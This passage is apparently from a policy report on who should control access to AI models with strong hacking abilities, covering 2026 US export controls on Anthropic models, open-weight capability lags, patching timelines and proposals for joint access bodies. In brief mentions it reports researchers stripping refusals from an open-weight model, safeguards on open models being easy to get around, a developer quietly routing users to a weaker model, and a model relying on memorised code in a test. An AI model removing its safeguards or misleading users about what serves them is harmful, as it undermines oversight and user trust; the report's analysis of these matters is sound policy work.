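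On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Officials had asked for the limit, and OpenAI called it a short-term step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

Lutnick ended the controls on 30 June, but press accounts differ on how much access came back. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his wording, which completely withdrew the controls of 12 June, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. However, only Fable returned to customers worldwide, on 1 July. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had restored Mythos to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its other American and foreign partners. A one-line update the next day describes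 access to both models as restored, but only the approved organisations had Mythos back, and ENISA was among those still waiting.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for any foreign national | Nobody | Nobody |
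| 26 June | Commerce exempted the organisations in its annex | Nobody | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June to 1 July | Commerce withdrew all the controls | Customers worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The government therefore kept its influence over who used Mythos after it had given up its legal control. Anthropic's promises partly explain this. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep its commitments, but Commerce could act even if it does.

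Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that ruled out using its review as a mandatory approval process.

Fable came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. The filter therefore inconvenienced ordinary customers to fix a problem that, on Anthropic's evidence, was minor.

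### Whether the law allowed it

Commerce often sends letters like the one of 12 June. They usually require a company to get a licence to sell chips or chip-making equipment to a particular Chinese buyer, and Commerce keeps them private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore says the method is not new, but calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

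Mayer Brown raises a more basic problem, which is that giving customers access to Fable may not be an export at all. A customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and receives text back, and the model never leaves those servers. Commerce told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, and the opinions were still on its website in June. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. Mayer Brown does accept that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do.

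On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) questioned Lutnick about the directive's new use of export law. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. Legion argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, its lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled on whether Commerce had the power to issue the directive.

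In mid-November, Commerce issued controls on remote access to advanced chips, but these did not settle the matter either. A company now needs a licence to supply such chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to firms headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule covers renting chips, not querying a model on Anthropic's servers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that Commerce may lack clear authority even for this, because Congress has still not passed the remote-access bill. If Commerce sent another letter like the one to Anthropic, the same legal dispute would arise again.

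### Secret thresholds

Officials finished the framework for Trump's voluntary review by the 1 August deadline but refused to publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

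Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. It compares AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of science and regulation to make safe. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no proper test to hide. On its account, the review is useful mainly because officials learn early what is coming, and a country would naturally keep that knowledge to itself, especially anything it learns about attack. This argument is reasonable if officials only look at models, but it does not justify secret criteria for deciding which companies may use them.

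De Mooy shows how the government could keep its tests secret and still publish its rules. For decades, US export controls have published exact thresholds for encryption strength and computer speed, while the government's assessment methods have stayed classified. The chip rule of November works the same way, with a published threshold of 12 million units of processing performance. For AI, De Mooy suggests a public screen that tells a developer whether to expect a review, followed by classified tests of the model. She warns against relying only on the computing power used in training, because later changes can make a model more dangerous without using much more computing power.

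She would also set a deadline after which a developer could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. A developer would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority. A smaller company left off the approved list needs reasons even more, since it cannot call the White House to ask. The government could do all this without revealing how it tests whether a model can attack a power grid.

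RUSI notes that the European Union's AI Office can also demand access to a model for evaluation, but its powers are defined in published articles of the AI Act. Developers are still reluctant to cooperate, because the AI Office is a regulator and could use what it learns against them. So published rules alone would not make every company trust the government that applies them.

### Allies without a vote

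The accountability argument is weakest outside the United States. A German power company may depend on the decisions of an American Commerce Secretary whom German voters cannot remove. Semafor reports that this dependence frustrated European officials and other allies in June, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

Leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, met in Évian, France, five days after the directive. Chatham House describes attempts there to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced American AI. The talks produced no agreement. RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, but did not discuss the directive or reach a conclusive result.

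If Lutnick had used a scheme of this kind to exempt trusted countries from the start, as he later exempted American institutions, European defenders might have kept their access in June. But an exemption that Washington can withdraw on its own gives an ally little more security than it has now. Chatham House also expects countries outside the scheme to fear falling further behind in cybersecurity.

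Britain's experience shows that even a close US ally cannot always count on access to American models. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and it helped check Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. In a letter that month, the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

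In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, says this reversed a US policy that had required White House approval first. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

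The US government has a case for testing models first, because foreign testers could leak a model or reveal a flaw before American agencies have dealt with it. But American agencies can also use the British institute's findings, and delaying its work gives up some of that help. Countries with less diplomatic influence than Britain may have to wait longer.

### One party holding the switch

The events of the summer showed that a government would cut off access, which had been one doubt about government control. A developer may hesitate to suspend a paying customer, but Commerce took one evening to stop a product that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, later defended the government's speed, saying that in two weeks it had protected American security while keeping the country's lead in AI. The reversal also counts partly in the government's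 favour, since officials changed course after examining the evidence.

Most of the people who lost access in June had broken no rule. This is a problem because conditions work only if customers who follow them can expect to keep the model. If a security firm has a 2% chance each month of losing access through a political decision, whatever it does, it will keep the model for about 50 months on average. If the chance rises to 10%, the average falls to 10 months. Expulsion for misconduct would then take away only about a fifth as much future access as before, so the firm would have less reason to follow the rules. An unpredictable government therefore weakens its own threats, even if each of its decisions is defensible.

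A single decision-maker can also use its control over access to settle other disputes. In February and March 2026, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over how the military could use its models. They ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company. Judge Rita Lin struck down the blacklisting in late August. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

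This does not prove that the June directive was also retaliation. Just Security mentions speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, but OpenAI also had to limit its release that month, which points to a broader policy. Still, the court case shows that the worry is fair. It also shows that an American company can get a remedy, but this one took about six months, and a hospital that lost access to a model in June would have needed one within days.

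Sharing control over access among several parties would not fully solve the problem. An access body whose models ran on American companies' servers would still operate under American law, and the Commerce Department could send those companies another letter. The body could at least publish its criteria and explain its decisions, so that outsiders could see when the US government had overruled it. In June, nobody outside the government could compare the decision with any agreed standard.

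Other countries can also respond by becoming less dependent on US AI. RUSI reports that the shutdown encouraged European plans for home-grown AI, and that a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, plans to design a fully sovereign model. RUSI also expects some countries to rely more on open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from China's Alibaba. When a country makes this shift, the US government loses control over access for some of that country's defenders, and perhaps for some attackers.

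## Access should be broad and defences stronger

Countries that fear losing access to American models can turn to open-weight ones, and so can attackers. The third camp therefore doubts that any restriction on who may use a model will work for long. It would instead give most people access and focus on making computer systems harder to attack. The same doubt applies to a joint access body, because it could not control developers outside it even if every member followed its rules.

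"Broad access" can mean two things. A developer could open a hosted model to anyone who signs up, and still watch for misuse and ban accounts. Or it could publish the weights and permanently give up that control. Most of the disagreement is about publishing the weights.

### The Stimson Center's argument

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued for broad access and stronger defences in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (29 June 2026). The paper cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and concludes that an open model as capable as Mythos would be widely available within a year. Foreign closed models outside American oversight would probably catch up as well. A restriction therefore helps only briefly, and it takes time, money and political attention away from work that would still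 be useful afterwards. That work includes faster patching, and monitoring that can spot an intruder's behaviour even when nobody knows which flaw let them in.

The Stimson Center also opposes restricting open models. It argues that they are cheap and easy to adapt, that outsiders can inspect them, and that if American companies stop making them, much of the world will use Chinese ones. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but objects to turning that restriction into a permanent policy.

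The claim about money is the weakest part of this argument. The Stimson Center points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget. But it gives no evidence that the White House proposed the cut to pay for access controls, and Anthropic pays its own vetting staff. The claim about attention is more plausible, since senior officials spent much of June on a single bypass.

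The Stimson Center argues more convincingly that the bottleneck is patching flaws rather than finding them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted around 1,500 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos (*Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos*, 2026). Broad access could make the bottleneck worse, because thousands of new users searching for flaws would send their reports to the same overworked maintainers, so it helps most when the people who find a flaw can also fix it.

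### Power in a few hands

The Stimson Center worries about how those who control access to AI will use that power. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent some requests to a weaker model without telling users, because they looked like distillation (training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers). Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. The Stimson Center accepts that Anthropic meant well, but fears that a less scrupulous company could use the same methods to control what people learn. It also fears that officials could use model reviews to punish companies that displease them.

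The market could also concentrate power. Just Security expects many schools, hospitals and utilities to move to cloud services run by the few companies with early access to the strongest models. These institutions might well become more secure, but a handful of firms would then be responsible for their security.

Opening a hosted model such as Mythos to everyone would only partly solve this, because Anthropic would still run it and could withdraw it. Publishing the weights would remove that power, but also any chance of stopping an attacker. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu, so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this result, but independent testers have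 also found open-weight safeguards easy to get around.

The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting one company or government control access permanently, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. A joint body would spread the decision among more people, but if established companies dominated it, a small applicant might fare no better.

### How long a gate lasts

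Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it measured the lag by counting back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

The scores come from an index that combines many benchmarks. Because they are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

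Epoch gives two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also sometimes withhold their best models, and the index excludes models with too few public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months rather than Epoch's four. But it also notes that private testers often run open-weight models through outside providers, who may run them badly.

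A model can be good at mathematics and poor at hacking, so an access body would need a separate estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber. Britain's AI Security Institute published one in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, including one on a company network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

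AISI has fewer results for the longer attacks, so it treats them as weaker evidence. The simulated networks also had nobody defending them, but the institute did not try to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underrated them. The biggest limitation is that the closed models that the open-weight models matched came out before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. We cannot tell from AISI's estimate how long open-weight models would take to make the same jump.

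Zhipu, which released GLM-5.3 in August, at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, as Kumari reports. On this one test, the lead that Anthropic protected by restricting access to Mythos Preview lasted about four months.

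Other tests of GLM-5.3 suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that it is six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If Epoch counted from the August release, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 multistage attacks, although this was the firm's best result for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that, in a separate test of finding flaws, code memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model might therefore do worse on private software that was not in its training data. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so this does not necessarily widen the gap.

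Some claims that open models had caught up were premature. In June, while Fable was still offline, SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* argued that GLM-5.2 had already undermined the case for restricting Mythos. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. A later open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 32% on the Chrome benchmark in CAISI's tests. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

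Restricting access to one company's model can also lose much of its value before any open-weight model catches up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) say the two were on par on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 did at least have safeguards, and OpenAI could ban users.

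The June shutdown is a starker example, since every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration that prompted it. That was one fairly easy task, however, so it is little evidence of whether other models could do Mythos's hardest work. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable does, which gives users an alternative that American export controls cannot restrict.

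### How much time is left for patching

Gated access can give defenders a head start only until an equally capable open-weight model comes out, and waiting for admission uses up part of that time. AISI estimates that open-weight models match closed ones after four to seven months. With that lag, an organisation that takes two months to be admitted has two to five months to use the model before attackers can get an open-weight equivalent.

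| Wait for admission | Protected time with a four-month lag | Protected time with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, Anthropic's target for Red Team Access | About 3.5 months | About 6.5 months |
| Two months | 2 months | 5 months |
| Three months, about what ENISA waited after Anthropic's offer | 1 month | 4 months |

Speed matters most when the lag is short. Cutting the wait from two months to one increases protected time by half if the lag is four months, but by only a fifth if it is seven. An access body that took two months to decide would need to be much better than a developer at choosing applicants to make up for the delay.

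Patching has to fit into whatever time remains. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains that the finder of a serious flaw customarily gives the vendor up to 90 days to release a fix before going public. If an organisation gets access after two months and finds a flaw on its first day, the fix could arrive as late as the end of month five. That is a month too late if the lag is four months, and two months early if it is seven. Customers then have to install the fix, which has for years taken weeks to months, according to Just Security. This is partly because technical staff often have to check that a fix will not crash anything, and many fixes require them to shut systems down for a while, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

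Releasing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser. By late October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could do something similar with Firefox fixes that users had not yet received. Organisations that patch slowly therefore face more risk than before, whether or not anyone restricts Mythos.

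### Whether a short delay is worth having

Supporters of a gate can reply that defenders do not need to fix everything in time. Any flaw they fix during the protected period stays fixed after the open-weight model arrives, and one fix to a popular browser protects everyone who installs it, including people who never had access to Mythos. Defenders can also start with the flaws that matter most. Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered flaws. AI will probably raise that share, but a flaw in every web browser will still matter much more than one in a program that few people use.

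Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more optimistic about openness. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, and he argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who heads the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right about the organisations they have in mind, since most hospitals lack the AI engineers that Hugging Face employs.

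Data on patching could settle much of this, but the public figures are mostly counts of flaws found. The German Marshall Fund reports that average repair times fell by roughly 47% in 2025, but it doesn't give the starting figure, so the new average could be a week or three months. To settle the question, developers would have to publish how many of the serious flaws found through their programmes had a fix by the time a comparable open-weight model appeared, and how many affected machines had installed it. They would need to report hospitals and water utilities separately from cloud companies, ideally with figures for similar organisations that had no access, for comparison.

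Anthropic could also run GLM-5.3 on the April versions of the software and count how many of Glasswing's flaws it finds. If users had installed fixes for most of those flaws by August, restricting access worked. If most were still open, the third camp would be right that faster patching deserved the effort more than restricting access did.

### Why biology may be different

In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same tool as attackers, and a software fix costs almost nothing to copy. Just Security therefore calls Glasswing's approach uniquely effective for cyber risks and says other dangers may need a different one. A model that helps design a pathogen might also help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions, which would probably take longer than a head start of a few months.

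The lag may also be different. AISI warns that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. Closed models were already strong in biology a year ago. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models beat its baseline of PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry by up to 60% on open-ended questions. Answering questions is much easier than making a pathogen in a laboratory, though AISI also found that models were increasingly able to help people do lab work.

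The case for broad access is therefore weaker in biology, because the capability could spread long before the defences were ready. Restricting access only until the next open-weight release would not help much either. Developers of open-weight models would also have to withhold the capability until the defences were ready, and some of the leading developers are in China, beyond the reach of American regulators.

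## A neutral joint body should decide

The fourth camp wants a joint body to set the conditions of access for all its members, because one government's rules bind only the developers it can reach and one developer's rules bind only its own customers. The members might be governments, developers and organisations that defend networks. Supporters agree more on this aim than on how to achieve it. Under most of the 2026 proposals, members would share the work of writing criteria, but none of the proposals describes a body that could suspend a user.

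### Why no one should judge alone

Supporters start with the political judgments a company would have to make to choose applicants fairly. If Anthropic favoured applicants who would help democracies withstand attacks, it would have to decide which states count as democracies, whether a backsliding ally still does, and whom to help in a country where two sides claim to be the government. It would also have to decide how to respond if a powerful autocracy demanded the model its smaller neighbours had received.

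A narrower rule, such as admitting only credible defenders, has the same problem. An American company will naturally think first of the networks its American customers use, while someone in a small country might put their national cybersecurity agency first. Anthropic's staff could mean well and still have no mandate to decide which defenders come first.

A government does have a mandate, but only from its own citizens. In August, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (Aerdts, 2026) confirmed on behalf of the Dutch government that European users had lost Fable and Mythos in June because of an American decision, and that Europeans had no say in it and no way to appeal. Four days after the shutdown, the Dutch MPs Klos and Dassen (2026) had already argued in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* that the availability of AI must not depend on the unilateral decisions of other countries. But they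 asked for more European computing power, research and talent rather than a joint body. Anger at foreign control can lead to either, and a government can start building data centres without American agreement.

### Applicants who shop among developers

As more companies build hazardous models, a front company that one developer rejects has a better chance of getting access from another. If five developers each wrongly approved 5% of front companies, like the two in the earlier example, and their mistakes were independent, a front company that applied to all five would get access from at least one about 23% of the time. With a single decision covering all five, the figure would be 5%.

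The drawback is that good applicants who are wrongly rejected can't try another developer. Hardly any would be rejected by all five developers, but a single body as error-prone as each developer would shut out 20% of them. An appeals process that corrected half of those mistakes would cut that to 10%. A joint body therefore needs a working appeals process much more than any one developer does.

Shopping around between companies also weakens suspensions. A firm that Anthropic expels for attacking an unauthorised network can apply to OpenAI the next day. Unless the two companies share what they know, OpenAI sees only a business with the right certificates. Common criteria would not fix this, because the firm might meet all of them on paper.

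A shared register of suspensions would help, and each developer could still make its own decisions. But if every developer acted on the register automatically, one developer's mistaken suspension would shut an honest firm out everywhere. Competitors who agree to refuse the same customers may also face antitrust claims, which is one reason to have an independent body run the register.

### Pressure on one decision-maker

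In June, Lutnick needed to send only one letter to one company. If several members with different interests had to agree before a ruling could change, a government or a large customer would have to persuade as many of them as the voting rules required. This would also protect against a developer that wanted to forgive a profitable customer after a breach.

This works better against private pressure than against a legal order like Lutnick's. It also makes honest mistakes slower to correct. If a model is helping someone attack a hospital, there is no time for the members to meet, so someone must have the power to stop access first and explain afterwards.

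### Access in return for accepting conditions

The idea of pairing distribution with conditions is older than Mythos. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) described four possible institutions. In one of them, the Frontier AI Collaborative, governments and companies would together develop advanced AI systems or acquire them from others, then distribute them, especially to countries that might otherwise miss out. Ho and colleagues also suggested that states might accept common standards and monitoring in return for access to the technology.

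The Collaborative would take over the second task of an access regime, deciding who gets access. If it ran the models on its own servers, it could take over monitoring and suspension too. A body that only bought access from Anthropic would be much weaker, because Anthropic or the US government could cut off the body and everyone it served. Ho and colleagues also recognised that distributing such systems could spread dangerous uses along with beneficial ones.

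Their recipients were mostly countries, whereas Glasswing raised the question of access for individual companies and agencies. One response to Glasswing proposes that an outside body write the criteria and that an independent, democratically appointed regulator hold developers to them, so that no single developer would make the final decision on the most advanced capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute would get a right to test models with these capabilities, instead of relying on voluntary agreements. It could refer a model to the regulator, which could block public access until defences had caught up.

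Under this arrangement, the developer would no longer set the criteria, and an outside body would check its decisions. Responsibility for monitoring would not change. But a regulator that answers to one country's parliament is still national, so a German applicant would get a joint decision only if several countries agreed to share a regulator.

### Rules modelled on the disclosure of software flaws

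The Comcast staff who warned in May about gaps in protection also proposed a remedy called Responsible Advanced Access. They modeled it on coordinated disclosure, the custom of giving a vendor time to fix a flaw before publicizing it. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published their paper but does not necessarily share their views.

Before that custom took hold, some researchers published flaws immediately, some vendors denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered as a result. From the late 1980s, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University and similar teams worked out common rules, which later contributed to an international standard. The Comcast paper argues that these rules sped up security work because researchers and vendors knew what to expect from each other.

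They want public answers to five questions about early access:

- who is eligible
- what participants must do in return
- in what order organisations get access
- who convenes and coordinates the process
- who defines the rules, including the consequences of misuse

Their own answers are fairly general. They say eligibility should depend on how much harm would follow if an organisation stopped working, or on whether its technology would help reveal important flaws. Participants should protect the tool and share what they learn. They suggest existing American forums as the convenor, such as a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications or meetings run by NIST, the government's standards institute. They think the authority to convene already exists but nobody has turned it into a repeatable process.

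The proposal would therefore have the joint body set the criteria and leave the rest to developers, at least until somebody decides who enforces the rules. It would help the regional security firm understand its chances of getting access, and a published order of access would show whether a competitor had received it out of turn. Comcast has an interest in the proposal because it runs the kind of network that a risk-based rule would favour.

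The comparison with vulnerability disclosure is also weaker than it looks. A researcher who finds a flaw can publish it if the vendor stalls, so the vendor has a reason to cooperate. A water company that Anthropic denies access has no similar way to put pressure on Anthropic. Published rules would strengthen its complaint, but it would still need someone with power over Anthropic to hear it.

### The European Blueprint

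The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented on 7 July, also objected to secret criteria. The Commission promised a "European Blueprint" for structured access, developed with ENISA, by the end of the year. It will suggest criteria for each kind of applicant, from national authorities to researchers, along with security requirements and a simpler way for eligible organisations to get access. Developers would tell the EU early about planned access programmes. In direct response to the events of June, the Blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model.

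But the Blueprint will be guidance and put no new obligations on developers. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, ruled out new legislation to accompany the plan. Bertuzzi (2026) concluded in Euronews that Brussels could do little beyond making recommendations and trying to negotiate early access.

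Anthropic or the US government could therefore refuse access to a German company that tests power grids, even if the company has evidence that it meets the European criteria. The EU's legal powers mainly let it keep dangerous models out of Europe. Since August the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses systemic risks, and to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Blueprint gives the EU no way to make an American company grant access to a European hospital.

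### A forum for disputes between governments

On 12 June, a government overrode the developer's choices, so better criteria would not have helped anyone. The German Marshall Fund therefore proposes a transatlantic working group where the United States and Europe would resolve disputes over AI export controls. The group could build on a cybersecurity agreement the two sides have promised to pursue as part of their trade deal.

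Of the five tasks, this one is closest to hearing appeals, but only governments could bring a case. The German company would have to persuade its own government or the EU to take up its complaint, which a large power supplier could do more easily than a small testing firm.

The Fund also wants like-minded countries that together control the essential parts of the AI supply chain to form a wider coalition, which would agree on common access standards and coordinate controls. It rejects the existing multilateral export-control groups for this role because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists of restricted goods too slowly for AI.

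The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have asked for something similar. At a G7 lunch in June, they jointly called for an international coalition with binding rules, including on structured access to advanced models. They wanted the United States to lead it and its semiconductor controls to exclude adversaries. Such a coalition would be joint but hardly neutral. G7 leaders also could not agree even on the trusted-partner scheme they discussed at that summit.

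### What governments called for in the autumn

Between September and November, governments made three well-publicised appeals for cooperation. All three are about standards, testing and incident reporting, and none proposes joint control over who may use a hazardous capability.

Norway and Finland launched the first on 21 September. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission wanted companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and governments to share standards and reports of serious incidents. The access they wrote about was evaluators' access to models and poorer countries' access to expertise and the benefits of AI.

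The international institution that the leaders wanted UN members to explore would also bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold. Those states might then discuss who should use the model, but the text doesn't require them to. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency and sets no thresholds. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

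Governments and companies both signed the second appeal, the Paris Call of 9 November. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists six states among the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral, but not Google.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and a public collection of results that are safe to publish. Developers promised to have ways of shutting their models down. An access body would also need to cut off one customer without affecting the others, which shutting down a model cannot do. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or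 penalties.

President Macron later suggested giving the Paris Call more force by making acceptance of its principles a condition of access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This condition would apply to developers who want to sell a model, so it would not make it easier to remove a careless customer of a developer that had signed.

The third appeal came on 23 November from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, at an AI safety summit that the UN and the Barbadian government held in Bridgetown. The organisers had never planned to negotiate rules there, as Goldberg explained beforehand in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Guterres asked states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks and to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards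 within a year*, 2026). He also wanted comparable assessments, common terms and more capacity for countries to test AI in local conditions (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at Bridgetown that governments should make the ability to stop an AI system a condition of buying it. Barbados could then turn off a system it had bought, but it would still have no say in whether a foreign developer sold a hacking tool to somebody else.

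### Members, money and the power to suspend

The 2026 proposals say much more about criteria than about the body that would apply them.

| Proposal | Tasks it would move | Members | Funding | Power to suspend a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Criteria, with a check on developers' decisions | Democratically appointed, otherwise open | Not stated | Not stated, though it could block a model's public release |
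| Responsible Advanced Access | Criteria | Several American forums as candidates | Suggests government help, without amounts | Wants fixed consequences, but names no enforcer |
| European Blueprint | Criteria and a route for applicants | The Commission and ENISA write it | Possible joint purchase of access | Stays with the developer |
| Transatlantic forum | Disputes between governments | The United States and Europe | Not stated | Not stated |

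Membership matters because each proposal would leave somebody out. American forums would give European applicants no vote, and a transatlantic group would give none to India or Kenya. A UN body could include every country, but many would struggle to use the access it granted. Head Topics cites World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Requiring applicants to be able to protect the tool would exclude much of the poorer world, unless the body also paid for training or had someone else do the security work.

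The body's independence would also depend on who paid for it. If developers paid, the largest would have the most influence, and if the United States paid, its threat to stop could work almost as well as a formal veto. Charging applicants would avoid both problems but keep out small charities and water companies. The Comcast paper acknowledges that somebody must pay, since operators have to repair the flaws they find and developers have to supervise users. The UN's recent experience suggests that raising the money could be hard. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help countries build AI skills, but Berliner Zeitung found that the Bridgetown declaration named no donors.

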